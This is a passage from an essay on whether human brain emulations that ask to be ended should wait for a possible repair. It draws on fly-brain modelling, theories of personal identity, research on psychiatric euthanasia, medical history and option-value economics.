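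To block the suffering, the makers would leave the fault in place and cancel its effect, as Minnick's team did for one task in the fly. When the team removed the mushroom body, the region that contains the Kenyon cells, the flies stopped reaching any source of odour. The team then set a fixed value by hand for the number that determines how strongly the fly approaches an odour, and all 20 flies reached all three sources, even though the region was still missing.

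This was possible because the researchers had written the rule that used the number. Nobody knows of such a number for human despair. Physical pain from a simulated body is a more promising target, because it enters the brain model along known nerves, where the makers can stop it. Sandberg told Ars Technica that virtual painkillers could "literally leave out the signals that would correspond to pain". For an emulation whose only trouble is bodily pain, blocking those signals would probably be a reasonable alternative to death on the day it asks to die. Despair arises within the brain, so blocking it might dull every other feeling too.

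Researchers routinely use stored images to correct maps of fly brains, and the work is getting faster. Zanichelli and colleagues mention PATHFINDER, a 2025 AI system that increased proofreading throughput 84-fold on high-quality images. Once the makers have found the error behind the suffering, this kind of repair could pass the test.

The makers would also have to readjust the settings afterwards. In one of Yad and Nabila's tests, putting back weak connections that a filter had removed made the map more complete but the model much worse, with errors of 13 to 74 degrees, because the network had learned to work without them. An emulation might likewise feel worse halfway through a correction, so the makers should pause it until they finish.

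### When the scan missed something

Researchers can scan the tissue again only if the original imaging method preserved it. In one common method, a knife inside the microscope shaves off a layer of tissue after each image, and the layer is lost. In another, an ion beam burns each layer away. Array tomography keeps the slices in order on a wafer or tape, so researchers can stain and image them again. X-ray imaging generally leaves the sample intact, but the main project to X-ray a whole human brain does not aim to show individual synapses.

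Even if the slices survive, the chemicals used to preserve and stain them may have destroyed the molecules the investigator wants to see. The makers can't change the method after an emulation turns out to be in agony, so before they scan anyone, they should choose one that lets the tissue be scanned again and check which molecules it spares. A new scan can count as an alternative to death only if there is tissue left to scan and good reason to think it still contains the missing detail.

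The images can also be lost. Uncompressed images of one human brain would take up at least an eighth of the 16 zettabytes (16 billion terabytes) of storage that Zanichelli and colleagues estimate was available worldwide in 2025, so the makers will want to compress them. Researchers have already compressed brain images 128-fold without harming the later reconstruction of neurons. But a file good enough for tracing neurons may lack a detail that matters for mood. Since nobody yet knows which details an emulation needs, Zanichelli and colleagues expect that early projects will have to keep enough raw data to show the structures inside cells.

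Researchers may be able to infer some information that nobody recorded. Zanichelli's report describes work by Tavakoli and colleagues, who imaged mouse brain tissue together with labels for certain synaptic proteins. They then trained a program that accurately predicted the labels' locations from the tissue's structure alone. In principle, someone could train a similar program on donated human brains and apply it to images of a brain that no longer exists. Researchers can also measure how neurons behave in living human tissue removed during surgery, and look for rules that connect behaviour to structure.

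Such rules would have to work better than settings copied from someone else. When Yad and Nabila applied a network trained on one fly's wiring to another fly's, the results were close to random. Even good rules would mostly give typical values, so whatever was unusual about this person's receptors would be permanently lost.

That loss matters more for fidelity than for relief. Any serotonin system that a person can live with may be enough to make the emulation's life bearable, even if it differs from the original. The emulation might end up calmer or duller than the original person, and it could object to that. For now, this repair has an unknown effect and no expected date, so the makers could not use it as a reason to refuse a request.

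### Repair and replacement

Suppose the makers find that the scan missed 10,000 synapses and that this explains the suffering. If they add the synapses to the saved state of the suffering instance and resume it, they have repaired that instance. Starting a new emulation from the corrected scan would instead create a replacement.

Replacing the emulation by starting a new one from the corrected map is much easier than repairing it. An emulation that has run for a year has formed memories and habits, and many of its connections have changed as a result. Some of its neurons will have adapted to the lack of input from the missing synapses. To repair it, the makers would have to combine the corrected map with a year of changes, and a mistake could erase what the emulation learned that year or add a new fault.

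But the suffering instance gains nothing from a replacement. Even if the makers then end that instance, as it asked, they could have done so without waiting for the replacement. Makers who ask an emulation to wait should therefore tell it whether they are working on a repair for it or a replacement. If they say only that they expect a much better version in three years, they may mean a replacement, which gives the emulation no reason to wait.

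In one intermediate case, the makers might start a new emulation from the corrected scan and copy into it everything the suffering instance has learned since it started. It is unclear whether this would be a repair, because philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person over time.

### Whether the cured person is the one who suffered

In *Misbehaving Machines*, Shores (2011) describes two positions that the roboticist Hans Moravec contrasted in 1988. Under the body-identity position, a person survives only if the material of the body continues. Moravec preferred a pattern-identity theory, under which a person is a pattern and a process: "If the process is preserved, I am preserved."

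Bodily accounts of identity are hard to apply to emulations. A strict supporter would say that the original person died with the brain and that the emulation is someone new, but this leaves open whether the new person survives a repair. The hardware an emulation runs on is the nearest thing it has to a body. If hardware takes the body's place in the account, a repair on the same machines would cure the sufferer, whereas resuming the repaired state on other machines would create somebody else. It is hard to believe that the sufferer's survival depends on which processors the makers use, when the emulation could not notice the difference.

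Psychological accounts, of which Moravec's is roughly one, are based on features such as memory, character and intentions. They imply that a repair cures the sufferer if it preserves most of these, even if the makers copy the repaired state to another machine. The in-between case above would probably count as a repair too, if the copying worked. An ordinary replacement would remember the original person's life up to the scan but none of the suffering.

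How much this matters depends on how long the suffering instance has run. Shores argues that an emulation of a particular person would gradually diverge from the original. After ten years of experiences that a replacement lacked, the instance would be quite a different person from the replacement. If it had run for only an hour, the two would differ about as much as you differ from yourself with an hour's amnesia. So if the makers notice a fault within the first hour, stop the instance and start a corrected one, they have come close to curing the original instance, on a psychological account. This gives them good reason to check on a new emulation soon after it starts and to keep checking often.

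The makers could also copy the suffering instance, repair the copy and resume both. Each would remember asking to be ended. On a branching account of identity, both continue the person who asked, so that person has one future with relief and one without. Shores reports that Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap allows an emulation to be a "surviving continuer" of a person without being numerically the same person, and both branches could fit that description.

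Some philosophers hold instead that a person survives only if there is exactly one continuation. The repaired instance would then be the original sufferer only if no one had left the other instance running. That seems wrong, because the repaired instance is the same either way.

On any of these accounts, an unrepaired instance still needs relief. Nobody goes on suffering if the makers pause the sufferer, repair a copy of its state and never resume the unrepaired version. But if they resume the unrepaired version for even a day as a precaution, someone suffers for that day, and the other instance's recovery does not meet that person's request.

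One might also worry that the pause itself ends a person, so that even a careful repair produces a successor. *Killed by bad philosophy* describes a hypothetical patient who refuses brain surgery because it would involve an hour of brain death, then dies of the aneurysm that the surgery would have treated. The story makes the worry look harmful, but doesn't show that it is mistaken.

An emulation that shared the worry might prefer to be repaired in small steps while it keeps running. Moravec describes something similar in a story where a computer takes over a patient's brain layer by layer, and the patient confirms each time that nothing feels different. But the emulation would have to stay awake, possibly in agony, until the makers had finished.

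## Estimating whether and when a repair will come

Whoever judges a request has to estimate how likely a repair is and how long it will take to arrive. Nobody has made such a forecast for a human emulation, but psychiatrists who assess euthanasia requests face a similar task. Their patients usually aren't dying, the cause of the suffering is often unclear, and a better treatment could appear in the decades that many have left. The evidence suggests psychiatrists can't predict this very well.

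### Predicting who will recover from depression

People who debate psychiatric euthanasia often use treatment-resistant depression as an example of a mental illness with no remedy. Nicolini, Jardas and colleagues (2023), in *Irremediability in psychiatric euthanasia*, reviewed the research to see whether the example is a good one. They examined whether psychiatrists agree on how to define treatment-resistant depression, what happens to these patients as a group, and whether anyone can predict which of them will recover.

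Studies define the term inconsistently. An earlier review counted 155 definitions in 150 studies, and about half the studies required at least two failed treatments. A patient could meet such a definition after two antidepressants failed, with many other treatments still untried.

Four studies followed treatment-resistant patients for about three years. Many of the patients were severely ill. They had been depressed for 16 to 22 years on average, and in one study 69% had already had electroconvulsive therapy (ECT). Still, 60% to 69% did well, which usually meant full or partial remission. An assessor who declared all of them beyond remedy would have been wrong about most of them, though a third or more did not recover. The studies were small, with 71 to 118 patients each. Two used the same patients, and one research group ran all four.

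Researchers have used brain recordings, medical records and machine learning to try to predict individual patients' outcomes. Nicolini and colleagues found 22 such studies. Thirteen concerned patients whom several treatments had already failed to help, and all but two of those had fewer than fifty participants. In most, researchers tried to predict whether the patient would respond to one specific treatment, not whether any treatment would ever work.

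Suppose a patient has five treatments left, each with a 15% chance of working. A psychiatrist who always predicts failure will be right 85% of the time. But if the chances are independent, the probability that at least one treatment works is 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%. The real figure would be lower, because someone who has not responded to four drugs is less likely to respond to a fifth. Still, the makers of an emulation could reasonably expect each attempted repair to fail and yet expect one to succeed eventually.

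Only one of the 22 studies covered ordinary care over as long as two years. It used Dutch data on 804 people with depression, and its model identified 47% of those who would still be ill at the end. Nicolini and colleagues seem too harsh in calling this chance level, because a model that finds half of the chronic patients with few false positives would be useful. But this model missed more than half, and nobody had tested it on a separate group of patients.

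The review concludes that psychiatrists cannot meet an objective standard of irremediability for depression. This follows if the standard demands an accurate prediction for each patient. The Dutch committees require only that the doctor could reasonably have become convinced that the suffering was irremediable. A doctor might reasonably be convinced of this about someone who has tried twenty treatments over thirty years, even without a validated model.

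It is unclear whether doctors' prognoses tend to be too pessimistic or too optimistic. *Assisted death in eating disorders*, a review of published cases, cites research in which prognoses were often inaccurate and tended towards pessimism. But in a 2000 study by Nicholas Christakis and Elizabeth Lamont, American doctors predicted how long 468 dying patients would live and overestimated survival about fivefold on average. Doctors who had known the patient longer were less accurate.

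### Judging the future by past treatments

Psychiatrists who have to judge whether suffering is irremediable, despite the uncertainty, mostly look at which treatments have already failed. *Irremediable psychiatric suffering in the context of medical assistance in dying* (van Veen, Ruissen and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 11 Dutch psychiatrists who had experience with requests for such assistance. They agreed that irremediability is a claim about the future, but they explained how they establish it by describing the patient's treatment history. One said, with some exaggeration, that ten psychiatrists who saw the same patient would write ten completely different letters.

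To reduce this disagreement, van Veen, Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Irremediable Psychiatric Suffering in The Context of Medical Assistance in Dying*, ran a Delphi study, in which experts rate statements, see a summary of each other's comments and then rate revised versions. Fifty-three Dutch and Belgian psychiatrists took part in the first round and 47 in the second. Some, but not all, would consider performing euthanasia for psychiatric suffering themselves. The researchers accepted the 13 criteria that at least 70% of participants agreed with.

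Five of the criteria concern diagnosis. The patient needs a formal diagnosis, an account of how the illness arose and developed, and a check for circumstances that cause it or keep it going. At least two psychiatrists must confirm the diagnosis independently. The fifth criterion limits the number of new tests a patient must undergo.

The other eight concern treatment:

- The patient has tried the appropriate drugs, if side effects allowed, without significant relief.
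- The same is true of ECT, where it is appropriate.
- The same is true of the psychotherapies that the guidelines recommend.
- The patient has had the offer of repeating a psychotherapy if there is reason to think that it would go better this time.
- At least one recovery-oriented treatment, which helps people regain control of their lives, has also failed.
- If necessary, others have made substantial efforts to improve the patient's social situation.
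- The suffering has lasted several years.
- There are limits to the number of treatments a patient must undergo.

One criterion especially relevant to emulations narrowly failed, with 66% agreement. It stated that the judgement must rest on the failure of past treatment because a reliable prognosis is often difficult. Even so, the criteria that passed mostly describe failed treatments. The researchers regard the 13 criteria as necessary but not sufficient, and say that someone still needs to test whether they predict anything. We can therefore learn from the agreement what experienced psychiatrists consider a fair procedure, but not how often patients who met the criteria would have recovered.

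A more recent attempt came from an October 2024 workshop of 18 psychiatrists, ethicists, lawyers, patient advocates and others. Their consensus statement, *Addressing ‘futility’ in psychiatry* (Kious, Levitt and colleagues, 2026), reports that the participants preferred to define a treatment as futile if its expected burdens exceed its expected benefits. The expected benefit is the sum of each good outcome's value multiplied by its probability, and the expected burden is calculated the same way. The statement defines a condition as irremediable if it has not responded to adequate trials of all available treatments that were worth trying by this standard.

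All the participants agreed that a treatment that is futile now may not be futile later, since the patient's goals might change, for instance, or side effects might become easier to bear. This is sensible, but it means that "irremediable" describes the patient's situation on a particular date. Someone deciding whether to wait also needs an estimate of how that situation will change, which the definition does not provide.

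### How much certainty to ask for

Most of the workshop's participants held that judgements of irremediability require only reasonable confidence, not certainty. They pointed out that doctors always decide on the basis of probabilities and values. One psychiatrist whom van Veen and colleagues interviewed said that people want complete certainty because the choice is between life and death, but that there will always be a "confidence interval" around the judgement.

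This seems right, since hardly anyone could qualify for euthanasia otherwise. But the reply leaves open how confident the assessor should be, and Nicolini and colleagues treat the acceptable level of reliability as an open policy question. Kious and colleagues say that a judgement about the patient's whole condition needs a higher standard than one about a single drug.

The comparison with the rest of medicine is also weaker than it looks. If a doctor wrongly decides that a dying cancer patient has no options left, the patient usually loses weeks or months of life. *Physician Assisted Death for Psychiatric Suffering* notes that most psychiatric disorders are not fatal, so patients may have decades in which to recover spontaneously or benefit from a new treatment. A wrong forecast can therefore deprive them of much more time, and an emulation that does not age could lose even more.

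Dutch psychiatrists are having this argument about young patients. *Child psychiatrists urge pause on some euthanasia for under-25s* (Dutch News, 2026) reports that child psychiatrists called in April for a pause on some euthanasia for people under 25. Seven people in that age group received euthanasia for psychiatric suffering in 2025. Marcel Mennen, who chairs a foundation that supports people seeking it, replied that existing guidelines already require extra caution and that a 22-year-old may have suffered severely for ten years. Both sides have a point, because a patient with a long life ahead is more likely to get a remedy eventually but may not get it soon.

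In June *Het RISE-onderzoek* (van Wijngaarden, van Thiel and colleagues, 2026), a large study for the Dutch health ministry, reported that many care professionals and people with experience of mental illness favour great restraint in psychiatric cases, partly because it is hard to establish that the suffering is hopeless.

A Dutch case shows how badly a forecast can go wrong. *Last-Minute Recovery of a Psychiatric Patient Requesting Physician-Assisted Death* describes a 36-year-old man diagnosed with therapy-resistant schizophrenia who had heard songs from his childhood all day for eight years. His doctors took the songs for hallucinations and gave him antipsychotics, which did not help. When he could no longer bear it, he applied to the Euthanasia Expertise Centre, which handles requests that patients' own doctors have not granted. After assessing him for a year, the centre sent him to an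 academic hospital for the compulsory second opinion.

The psychiatrists there concluded that the songs were intrusive thoughts, which need different treatment. They gave him citalopram, a common antidepressant, and the songs decreased within three weeks. They then added cognitive behavioural therapy, and a few weeks later he was in full remission. He withdrew his request and was still well nine months later.

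The case report favours a careful euthanasia procedure over a ban, and he might never have had the second opinion if he hadn't asked to die. His case can also be read as a near miss that shows why psychiatric patients should not have access to euthanasia. The most important point for forecasting is that his recovery required no new discovery, because the treatment already existed and his doctors had been treating the wrong fault. An emulation's makers could make the same mistake, for example by spending two years adjusting its serotonin system when the problem was a merged pair of neurons. A second team should therefore look for the fault from scratch before anyone estimates how long a repair will take.

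### What happens to people who don't get euthanasia

If most psychiatric patients whose requests for assisted dying failed later recovered, that would be a strong reason to make others wait. But nobody has followed a large group of refused patients for long enough to find out. *Last-Minute Recovery* reports that the Expertise Centre received 640 psychiatric requests in 2018 and helped 56 patients to die. It is unclear what happened to the rest.

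The best follow-up study, *Wish for euthanasia persists for at least one year* (2021), tracked 66 people for a year after the Expertise Centre declined their requests for euthanasia. Fifteen of them died, three by suicide. Almost all the survivors still wanted euthanasia at the end of the year, and they were often not doing well. But more than half suffered mainly from an accumulation of complaints of old age, which rarely go away, so the study provides little evidence about how often younger psychiatric patients recover.

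Evenblij, Pasman and colleagues (2019), in *Euthanasia and physician-assisted suicide in patients suffering from psychiatric disorders*, asked Dutch psychiatrists about the last request for euthanasia or assisted suicide they had refused. They received details of 66 patients, most of them under 65. Fifteen were known to have died, ten of them by suicide, and 44 were not known to have died. Ten suicides is a lot, but the psychiatrists had refused the requests at different times and may have remembered the tragic cases better. We also can't tell from the survey how many of the ten would have recovered if they had lived.

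In about half of the cases, one reason for refusal was that the patient had not tried all the alternatives. Most of those patients could still have tried medication, and over half could have tried psychotherapy. They differ from an emulation whose makers have no treatment to offer yet.

*Requests for Medical Assistance in Dying by Young Dutch People* (Schweren, Rasing and colleagues, 2025) examined 397 applications to the Expertise Centre by 353 people under 24. The applicants withdrew 47% of these applications and the centre rejected 45%. Another 3% ended in an assisted death and 4% in suicide while the application was open. The withdrawals are not a reliable count of recoveries, because over half of them came before the application was complete. Some applicants may have felt better, while others may have been unable to complete the paperwork. The study did not track anyone after their file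 closed.

Doctors can easily misread a patient's silence too. Pasman, Willems and Onwuteaka-Philipsen, in *Wat gebeurt er nadat een euthanasieverzoek is afgewezen?* ("What happens after a euthanasia request is refused?"), warn that silence can wrongly suggest that the wish to die has passed, and advise doctors to raise the subject again. In a Belgian interview study, *The impact of the euthanasia assessment procedure*, patients whose requests had been ignored said this had worsened their mental state, and some had considered suicide again. Patients who felt heard described relief.

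Having a euthanasia request accepted can also make life more bearable. Of 100 Belgian psychiatric patients who asked for euthanasia, 48 had their requests accepted, and eight of those then postponed or cancelled it because having the option gave them enough peace of mind to go on. So part of their suffering came from feeling trapped, and they needed no new treatment to relieve it. An emulation may well feel more trapped than any patient, because its makers control whether it runs. A credible promise to end the emulation if the repair fails might help it to wait.

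On the whole, these studies show that after a refusal, the wish to die often persists for at least a year, and some people die by suicide. They don't give a recovery rate that we could apply to anyone, let alone an emulation.

### The cure for AIDS that came in time for some

An effective treatment for AIDS arrived soon after many patients had chosen to die. French researchers isolated HIV in 1983. The first drug against it, AZT, reached patients in 1987, but the virus soon became resistant. In 1993 a large British and French trial found that starting AZT early did not help people live longer, and many doctors and patients lost hope.

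In 1996, Patrick Bindels and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* on 131 gay men in an Amsterdam cohort who had developed AIDS between 1985 and 1992 and died before 1995. Twenty-nine of them, or 22%, had died by euthanasia or assisted suicide. Also in 1996, trials showed that a combination of three drugs could suppress HIV to undetectable levels. Some patients who had been close to death went back to work. In the United States, the death rate from AIDS fell by nearly half in 1997.

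We can't conclude that the 29 men should have waited, because most people with AIDS at the time lived only a year or two after diagnosis, and those who asked for euthanasia were generally near death. A man who chose to die in 1990 would almost certainly not have lived until 1996, though one who chose to die in late 1995 might have, if he was not too ill.

The forecast for HIV treatment also changed quickly. In 1993 nobody could have given a date for an effective treatment. By 1995 drug companies were testing protease inhibitors in large trials, and a well-informed doctor could have told a patient that a much better treatment might be a year or two away. Forecasts of repairs for emulations would need revising whenever the evidence changes, because a two-year-old estimate could be badly out of date.

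An emulation in the position of these men would not die of its fault, so it would still be there when the treatment came. This makes waiting more worthwhile if a cure is coming, but without one, the suffering would continue unless someone decided to end it.

### Huntington's disease and the limits of knowing the cause

Huntington's disease gradually destroys a person's control of movement, thought and mood, and usually begins in middle age. Researchers identified the gene in 1993. The fault is a short sequence of DNA that repeats too many times, and a blood test can find it decades before any symptoms. Because the diagnosis was so exact, it was reasonable to hope that a treatment would follow fairly soon.

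But it took much longer. Drugs such as tetrabenazine reduced the involuntary movements without slowing the disease. A later drug, tominersen, acted more directly by making cells produce less of the harmful protein, but it didn't help patients. Roche stopped giving it in its main trial in 2021, and patients on the more frequent dose did worse than those on a placebo.

The first really promising result came in September 2025, 32 years after the discovery of the gene. The company uniQure reported that a gene therapy, which surgeons infuse into the brain, had slowed the disease by 75% over three years. That figure came from comparing 12 patients on the higher dose with similar patients outside the trial. In November 2025 uniQure said the US regulator no longer considered this comparison an adequate basis for approval. Even if the result holds up, the therapy slows the disease and does not restore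 the brain cells that patients have already lost.

A repair may still be far off when the makers have found the fault. AIDS had an effective treatment 13 years after researchers found its cause, but Huntington's still had no approved treatment for the underlying disease after 32 years. In both cases, the state of the candidate treatments was a better guide to the remaining wait than how well people understood the cause.

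### What carries over to emulations

Much of the delay in treating Huntington's came from problems an emulation would not have. Drugs are hard to get into the right brain cells, and the damage begins long before the symptoms. The makers of an emulation could change any value in the model within seconds, undo the change if it went wrong, and restore a state they had saved before any gradual damage began.

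Being able to inspect a system fully is a great advantage, but they might still not understand it well enough to know which value to put in. In the fly's overactive smell system, for example, correcting the mislabelled neuron was not enough.

A forecast for an emulation should estimate each stage of the repair separately. The makers have to find the fault, work out what should replace it, and make the change in the suffering instance without causing new harm. Suppose they have a 50% chance of finding the fault within a year, a 40% chance of then working out the correction in time, and an 80% chance of applying it safely after that. The chance of a repair within the year is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 16%. Finding the fault raises that chance to only 32%, though the team may then feel that it is nearly done.

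The psychiatrists' method of looking back at failed treatments is harder to apply to emulations. An emulation in its first week has not yet had a treatment fail, so its suffering could not count as irremediable under the Delphi criteria, but it might count immediately under the workshop's definition, because the makers would have no available treatment worth trying. Neither answer helps much in predicting a repair, because a new emulation has no treatment history and there is no record of earlier repairs to other human emulations.

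Failed repairs can gradually fill this gap. Imagine that the forecasters think a fault is equally likely to be one of two kinds. If it is fixable, the makers have a 50% chance of repairing it in each year they work on it. If it is not fixable with their methods, they will never succeed. The chance of a repair in the first year is then 25%. With every year that passes without one, it becomes more likely that the fault is the unfixable kind:

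| Years of failed work | Chance that the fault is fixable | Chance of a repair in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 33% | 17% |
| 2 | 20% | 10% |
| 3 | 11% | 6% |
| 4 | 6% | 3% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the forecasters are unsure how hard the problem is. Makers who put their chance of success that year at one in four every January are not learning from their failures. They can justify repeating the estimate only if something has changed, such as a new way to recover missing chemistry from old images. Forecasters learn nothing about how fixable the fault is from years in which the makers did no work on it, though they do gain some reason to think the makers may not work on it next year either.

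The forecasters would also need a starting estimate. Human psychiatry is a poor source, since patients can recover spontaneously and an emulation with a wrong setting probably wouldn't, unless it adapted to the setting. The repair record of ordinary software is too encouraging, because engineers designed that software but not the brain an emulation copies. Repairs to animal emulations would be the closest match, though they would mostly concern faults that show in behaviour.

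### Who should make the forecast

The makers' evidence is indispensable because they know the emulation best, but people are generally poor at predicting how long their own projects will take. In a 1994 study, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students when they would finish their theses. The students expected to need 34 days on average but needed 56, and fewer than a third finished by their predicted date. In a later experiment, people predicting when someone else would finish did not share this optimism. They paid more attention to past delays and less to the plan.

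The makers may also want to predict an early repair so that they can keep their only working example and postpone admitting that they created someone whose suffering they cannot relieve. But if the emulation costs millions a year to run and attracts bad publicity, they could benefit from declaring it beyond repair. An outsider therefore can't simply assume that the makers are too optimistic and adjust for it.

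A further problem is that the makers' forecast depends partly on how many people they themselves assign to the repair. When they say it will take two years, they are also promising to do the work. Doctors rarely have this problem, because a psychiatrist's forecast does not usually change how much research other people do on depression. Forecasters should ask what staff and money the estimate assumes, and who will pay if the company loses interest.

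The emulation should not have to make the forecast either. It knows better than anyone how bad its suffering is and whether an attempted repair has eased it, but it probably can't tell how hard the fault is to fix. If it is severely depressed, its pessimism about the repair might be a symptom. This possibility is a reason to get the estimate elsewhere, but it doesn't make the request less competent.

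The best forecasters would be independent modellers working with a psychiatrist, as for the rest of the medical assessment, and they should see the record of failed repairs. Before seeing the makers' figure or each other's, each should write down the chance of a repair within a month, a year and five years, and the chance that one ever comes. If the answers range from 5% to 60%, whoever judges the request should see that range as well as the average, because it shows how uncertain the forecasts are. The consensus statement similarly advises psychiatrists to consult outside experts, patient advocates and ethicists before they call a whole condition irremediable.

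Everyone should also agree beforehand on what counts as a repair, ideally in wording the emulation has approved. Otherwise the makers could forecast a cure, deliver a 10% reduction in pain and record a success.

Outsiders would still need a way to check the makers' judgement, and the makers can provide one before they emulate a person. Each time they find a fault in a fly or mouse emulation, they could record how long they expect the repair to take and, later, how long it took. If their mouse repairs usually take three times as long as predicted, the forecasters should start by tripling the makers' next estimate.

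## Weighing a possible repair against suffering now

Two people could agree that an emulation has a 16% chance of being repaired within a year and still disagree about whether it should have to wait. Bioethicists have had this disagreement about psychiatric patients since the 1990s. Some think any real prospect of recovery justifies refusing a request to die. Others think a cure that nobody can provide yet is no reason to refuse, and still others think it depends on how good the prospect is.

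### Three views of a cure that might come

*Irremediable Psychiatric Suffering in the Context of Physician-assisted Death* (van Veen, Ruissen and Widdershoven, 2020) reviews 50 articles on the subject. Many of the writers wanted to bar psychiatric patients from assisted death because some of those patients might recover and death is irreversible. The philosopher Christopher Cowley wrote in 2013 that a psychiatrist "in any sort of doubt" should "err on the side of keeping her alive". In 2017 the psychiatrist Brendan Kelly denied that we can ever call a mental illness untreatable. Samochowiec (2025), in *Should we consider assisted suicide a clinically and ethically valuable option*, likewise objects that nobody can be certain such an illness is incurable. Miller (2015) argues that professional integrity should keep doctors from helping a patient to die if further treatment might still restore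 the will to live.

Cowley also argued that a patient who truly wants to die can do so without a doctor, and that dying this way protects autonomy better. An emulation cannot do this, because other people control the computer it runs on. Anyone who refuses its request to die therefore decides that it will go on living, which makes the refusal harder to justify.

Other authors think that future cures should not count. Jacob Appel accepted in 2007 that psychiatric patients have more time than most in which a discovery could help them, but concluded that the patient should decide whether to wait for it. Schuklenk and van de Vathorst argue that because we don't make competent patients with other chronic conditions wait for treatments that do not exist, it is unfair to demand this of people with treatment-resistant depression. Some defenders of this view add that it is worse to let a majority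 suffer without remedy than to let a minority die who would have recovered. This assumes that most patients would not recover, but in the follow-up studies of treatment-resistant depression, most did well.

Canadian guidance on assisted dying gives almost no weight to future cures. *Interpreting and operationalizing the incurability requirement in Canada’s assisted dying legislation* (Gupta and Downie, 2025) describes a model standard from 2023, under which a condition is incurable if no reasonable treatments remain. The doctor and patient look for reasonable treatments among those that are recognised, available and potentially effective. Patients don't have to try an existing treatment if they have no access to it, so a treatment that hasn't been invented presumably counts for even less.

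If we applied this literally, an emulation could qualify in its first hour, even if its makers only needed to change one number to fix it. The same is true of the 2024 workshop's definition of irremediability. We don't know of a cure for any fault that nobody has investigated, but that doesn't mean there isn't one. Someone who wants to ignore future repairs should at least require a proper search for repairs that are already possible.

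Ron Berghmans, Guy Widdershoven and Ineke Widdershoven-Heerding took an intermediate view in 2013. Like Dutch law, they accept some uncertainty about whether a patient could recover, and they leave doctor and patient to decide together how much is reasonable. Applied to a future repair, their view is roughly the three-part Dutch test with a probability added. The prospect of repair justifies refusing the request only if the repair is likely enough, soon enough and not too burdensome.

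The Dutch criteria are "inherently vague", as Scott Kim and Trudo Lemmens have complained, but so are many useful criteria. Gupta and Downie compare the problem to removing grains from a heap of sand. Nobody can say at which grain it stops being a heap, or after which failed treatment a condition becomes incurable, but there are clear cases on both sides.

Suppose two emulations are in equal agony and both ask to die. The makers of the first have a repair that worked in eight out of ten mouse emulations, and they want a month to adapt it. The makers of the second don't know what is wrong and see a 1% chance of a repair within fifty years. Under Cowley's rule we would refuse both requests, and if we ignored future cures we would grant both. With a threshold, we could ask the first emulation to wait a month and let the second die, which seems clearly the best of the three results.

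Most Dutch psychiatrists seem willing to ignore possible future cures. Van Veen's review cites a survey of 248 psychiatrists in which 56% thought that possible new treatments should not count in these decisions, 22% thought they should, and 22% were neutral. Evenblij, Pasman and colleagues (2019), in *Public and physicians’ support for euthanasia in people suffering from psychiatric disorders*, also report the figure of 22%. But the question was only about the possibility of a future treatment, so some of the 56% might well ask a patient to wait a month for a drug that was about to arrive.

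The literature on the ethics of psychiatric euthanasia is more evenly divided. In *Should euthanasia and assisted suicide for psychiatric disorders be permitted?*, Nicolini, Kim and colleagues (2020) found about as many articles for the practice as against it. Non-clinicians wrote most of the articles in favour, and clinicians wrote most of those against.

### The argument that software is always repairable

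The makers of an emulation could give a reason for refusing that no doctor has. It goes roughly like this:

1. The state of an emulation is a long list of numbers, and its makers can change any of them.
2. Some list of numbers would be the same person without the suffering.
3. So a repair exists, and the makers only have to find it.
4. Suffering that has a repair is not irremediable, so no emulation can ever qualify to be ended.

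The first step is true and is an advantage over medicine. The second is plausible for most faults but not certain. The makers can always overwrite a miserable emulation with a cheerful one, but if little of the sufferer's memory and character survives, they have replaced the sufferer. If the scan lost a lot of information, there may be no way to tell which of the many possible happy people is the one who asked for help.

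The larger problem is in the third step, since a repair can exist without anybody being able to find it. Suppose an emulation's suffering depends on 20 settings that affect one another, each with two possible values. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations. If the makers need one minute of the emulation's subjective time to find out how each combination feels, testing them all will take about two subjective years, much of that time possibly in agony. With 300 such settings, there are more combinations than atoms in the observable universe. Makers who understand the fault can skip most of the search, but then the repair is feasible because of their understanding, not because the emulation is software.

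The argument would also mean that no human suffering is irremediable. A human body is an arrangement of atoms, and no law of physics prevents someone from rearranging the atoms of a dying cancer patient into those of a healthy person. If a remedy in principle were enough, the euthanasia laws would apply to nobody. Gupta and Downie make a similar point about Canada, where Parliament expressly excluded mental illness. It would not have needed to if mental illness could never be incurable, just as it doesn't need to exclude the common cold. This isn't conclusive, because a parliament might exclude something just to be safe.

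A more careful version of the argument holds that a saved emulation does not decay, so if civilisation lasts and research continues, somebody may eventually learn to repair almost any fault. This may well be true, but even a repair that is certain to come in some future century is of little use to someone who has to suffer until then. The argument is much stronger if the emulation can be paused in the meantime, but then it supports pausing the emulation rather than running it.

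### The value of keeping a choice open

People who say we should wait because death is irreversible are relying on an idea economists have studied since the 1970s. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed irreversible decisions such as whether to build on wilderness.

Suppose a dam would be worth 100 to a region, and leaving the valley wild would be worth either 160 or 20, with equal chances, depending on what biologists find there. If the region had to decide now, it would do better to build, because the wild valley is worth 90 on average. But if it waits a year for the biologists, it can keep the valley if the answer is 160 and build the dam if the answer is 20. It then gets either 160 or 100, which average 130. Even if the delay reduces that by 5, waiting is worth 25 more than building immediately.

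The OECD uses Arrow and Fisher's term for this kind of benefit, quasi-option value, and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only when there is uncertainty, the act is irreversible, and the delay brings an opportunity to learn. It does not depend on risk aversion, since the region in the example considers only average outcomes.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a related idea for business in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. A company that builds a factory it cannot resell gives up the option of first seeing whether demand grows. It should therefore build only if the expected profit covers the value of that option as well as the cost of the factory. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, treats this value as equivalent to the one in the earlier work.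 Mensink and Requate replied in 2005 that Dixit and Pindyck's value also includes any gain from postponing the decision, even if one learns nothing by waiting. Postponing a large expense can benefit a company, but when an emulation is in pain, the delay itself is the main harm.

Dixit and Pindyck briefly apply their idea to suicide. They criticise a 1974 economic model by Daniel Hamermesh and Neal Soss, in which people end their lives once the expected value of their remaining life falls below a certain level. They object that this leaves out the possibility that things might improve and the option of deciding later. *The Option Value of Life* (Burri 2019) develops this objection into a philosophical argument that, under uncertainty, staying alive often has a positive option value, which can make it rational to go on even if a bright future looks very unlikely.

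This argument supports waiting for a repair only under some conditions, one of which is that the emulation can still end its life later. If its makers refuse to allow this now "to keep the options open", and intend to refuse next year too, they remove the option that was supposed to make the wait worthwhile.

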